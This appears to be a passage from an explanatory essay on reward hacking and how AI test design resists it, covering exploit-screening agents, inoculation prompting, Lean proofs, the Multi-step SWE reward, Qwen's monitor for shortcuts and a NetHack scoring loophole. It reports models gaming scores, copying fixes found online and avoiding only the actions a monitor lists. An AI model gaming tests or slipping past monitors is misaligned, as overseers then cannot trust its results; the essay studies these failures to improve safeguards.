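Human experts can improve a test between runs. The mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve had a critic model check each setup, and a low-compute trial run exposed other mistakes before the main search began. Exploits still got through. Bäuerle and colleagues found that participants often launched a short search, watched what it exploited, changed the score, and restarted the search. One participant asked for a separate best score that counted only solutions with no violations.

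Another option is to screen programs after scoring them. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes Vesper, in which one agent writes a program and a second agent checks whether it exploits the scoring function. If the second agent flags the program, it can't become a parent. The task was to fit 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1, with the largest possible sum of radii.

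Each row of the table covers two runs with screening and two without. "History" means agents could look up the results of earlier attempts.

| Model writing the programs | Programs flagged | Best score with screening | Best score without screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, with history | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |
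| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini, with history | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |

Without screening, the stronger model also produced programs with scores above 10 billion. The last column omits them because the researchers discarded every score above 3. The circles' total area can't exceed 1, and for a given total area the sum of the radii is largest when all the circles are equal, so no valid score can exceed √(26/π), or about 2.88.

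Ishibashi and colleagues write that screening improved the stronger model's results, but their table shows a tie in one case and a lower score in the other. Screening used part of the token budget, so the stronger model produced about a quarter fewer programs. On this problem, one line of code that rejects impossible scores would have caught the most extreme exploits with almost no computation. An agent that reads programs should help more where nobody knows which scores are impossible, or where an exploit adds only a little to the score.

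The flagged shares are some evidence that a stronger model writes more exploits, though they come from two models, one task and very few runs. The weaker model did all the screening, so it may have missed subtle exploits.

### Limiting what a model learns from cheating

*Inoculation prompting* leaves the test unchanged and is meant only to stop cheating from leading to worse behavior. Developers permit or even request the cheating in the training prompt, then omit this permission when people use the model.

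In one version of the prompt for Anthropic's experiments on the spread of misconduct, the researchers asked the model to reward hack whenever it could and said this would help the developers understand their training environments. They reported that such prompts reduced the final level of other misconduct by 75% to 90%, even though the model exploited the tests more than 99% of the time.

The method doesn't teach the model to do the intended task, since an exploit earns the same reward as before. It left between a tenth and a quarter of the other misconduct in place. To use it, developers have to know which behavior to permit. Daniel Tan and colleagues found in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) that some prompts could still bring back the trait the method was meant to suppress.

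The effect of the permission may also spread beyond the prompt that contains it, as ChatGPT's goblins spread beyond the Nerdy personality. That was a different kind of training, so it doesn't show that inoculation fails, but it is a reason to test the finished model without the prompt.

### Tests that are nearly the goal

In some tasks, the test covers almost everything that people want. A program can confirm that the grid with 116 ones has no forbidden block by examining every choice of three rows and three columns. An 11 × 21 grid has 165 × 1,330 = 219,450 such choices, which a computer can check almost instantly. Hillis could also check whether a finished network sorts correctly by running all 65,536 patterns, though doing this for every candidate would have taken too much computation.

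Formal proofs extend this to much of mathematics. A proof assistant such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules, and a small core program makes the final check. Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof by reinforcement learning, with Lean as the test. A longer search gives such a system more chances to find a proof, but an invalid proof can pass only if the checking software has a bug.

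Most of the remaining risk lies in the statement to be proved. In Lean's natural numbers, which have no negatives, 2 − 3 is 0. The claim that a − b + b always equals a is therefore false, because 2 − 3 + 3 gives 3. A translation into Lean can also include contradictory assumptions, from which anything can be proved, so even a valid proof is worthless. When AlphaProof attempted the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, people translated the problems by hand. Dharna and colleagues regard mathematical proof as one of the strongest checks available, but they warn that a search can learn to exploit even a proof checker.

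Tests of software usually cover less, but designers can combine them so that success on one requirement can't make up for failure on another. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents keep extending their own programs, does this when the task is to make code faster. The reward is

r = c × v

where c is 1 if the outputs are correct and v is 1 if the speedup exceeds that of a reference solution. Both are otherwise 0. If the reward were c + v, a fast program with wrong outputs would earn half the maximum. With a product it earns nothing. The correctness check includes functions that the agent optimized in earlier steps, and most of the benchmark's other tests also recheck earlier work. An agent therefore generally can't pass a step by breaking something that it built before.

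Even this formula has a small flaw. The speedup is a geometric mean over several functions, but any function that became slower counts as unchanged. If one function runs four times as fast and another takes twice as long, the recorded mean speedup is 2 instead of the true 1.41.

### When checking becomes the bottleneck

No program can check directly whether code does what its user had in mind. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), a paper by Alibaba's developers of the Qwen models, argues that for coding agents, checking a solution is becoming harder than finding one, the reverse of what people usually assume. Agents can now write complex programs easily, while users often can't state everything they want until they see a program that lacks it.

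The paper judges a test by whether it is practical to use throughout training, how much of the user's intention it covers, and whether it remains reliable when a model optimizes against it. Most existing tests do well on only two of these three criteria.

| Test | Cheap at scale | Covers the intention | Holds up under optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | Yes | Only a thin layer | Relatively well |
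| Language model as judge | Yes | Yes | No |
| Review by human experts | No | Yes | Yes |

The time needed for expert review adds up quickly. If an expert takes ten minutes to review each program and training involves a million programs, the reviews take about 167,000 hours, or 83 years of full-time work for one person.

Ordinary users judge a system in the course of using it, but few of their judgments are clear. The Qwen team collected 535,737 exchanges between senior engineers and a coding assistant. A language model classified the engineers' messages, excluding opening requests, as 76.6% neutral, 20.0% negative and only 3.5% positive. When the assistant did well, the engineers usually moved on to the next request without comment.

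Using a model as judge is cheaper, but it can rank systems well and individual answers poorly. Qwen's judges used checklists to score web pages that eight models had built for 671 tasks. Their ranking of the models correlated well with the human one, at 0.81 to 0.91. When comparing two individual pages, the judges agreed with people only 34% to 41% of the time. Ties probably explain part of this low agreement, since guessing between two pages would give 50%. Training rewards individual answers, so agreement on individual comparisons matters more for a fitness test.

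Judges that saw only the code and screenshots also gave higher scores to longer code, and models trained on those scores wrote longer and longer code. The team then had software click, scroll and fill in forms on the finished page, so that the judge could see how the page behaved. Models trained with this judge got higher test scores, and their code did not keep getting longer.

The team's agents could pass unit tests without working out a fix themselves, for example by finding the original fix online. The researchers added a monitor that searched the record of each attempt for suspicious actions and reduced the reward when it found them. After each stage of training, another agent reviewed new attempts and added any new shortcuts to the monitor's list. The figures below are averages over three benchmarks.

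| | Trained without monitor | Trained with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed with no suspicious action | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with a suspicious action | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The total pass rate fell, so a developer who looked only at the unit tests would have preferred the model with far more suspicious passes. However, the monitor used in training also produced these figures. A shortcut missing from its list would count as a clean pass, and training would reward it. The drop to 0.6% shows that the model learned to avoid the listed actions. Finding out how much of the 60.5% was achieved without shortcuts would take a separate check, such as people reading a random sample of the passes.

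Checking the tasks also helped. The team used an agent to find tasks with unclear instructions or tests that didn't match the instructions. These flaws were much more common among tasks that a model never solved. Removing the flawed tasks improved results on two of three benchmarks and left the third about the same. It may also remove some of the reward for exploits, which add the most reward on problems that a model rarely solves honestly.

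The paper concludes that no fixed test can stay effective as models improve, and that developers must keep rebuilding their tests. An example from Dharna and colleagues supports the second point. In the dungeon game NetHack, one task is to find a character called the Oracle, several levels down. Earlier methods often failed, but a new agent scored a 40% success rate. It did this by staying on the first level, where it killed and ate a yellow mold that causes hallucinations. Monsters then changed their appearance at random, and when one next to the agent looked like the Oracle, the scoring program recorded a success. Earlier algorithms had never found this loophole, so the test had looked more reliable than it was.

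The paper overstates its evidence when it calls reward hacking an inevitable result of continued optimization toward an imperfect objective. The result it cites from Skalse and colleagues allows exceptions when a system has only a limited set of policies. The paper also cites Rice's theorem, which says that no single procedure can decide a nontrivial question about the behavior of every possible program. It is still possible to prove that a particular program is correct, or to require an agent to supply such a proof with its code. Someone would still have to define "correct" for that program and check that definition for omissions.
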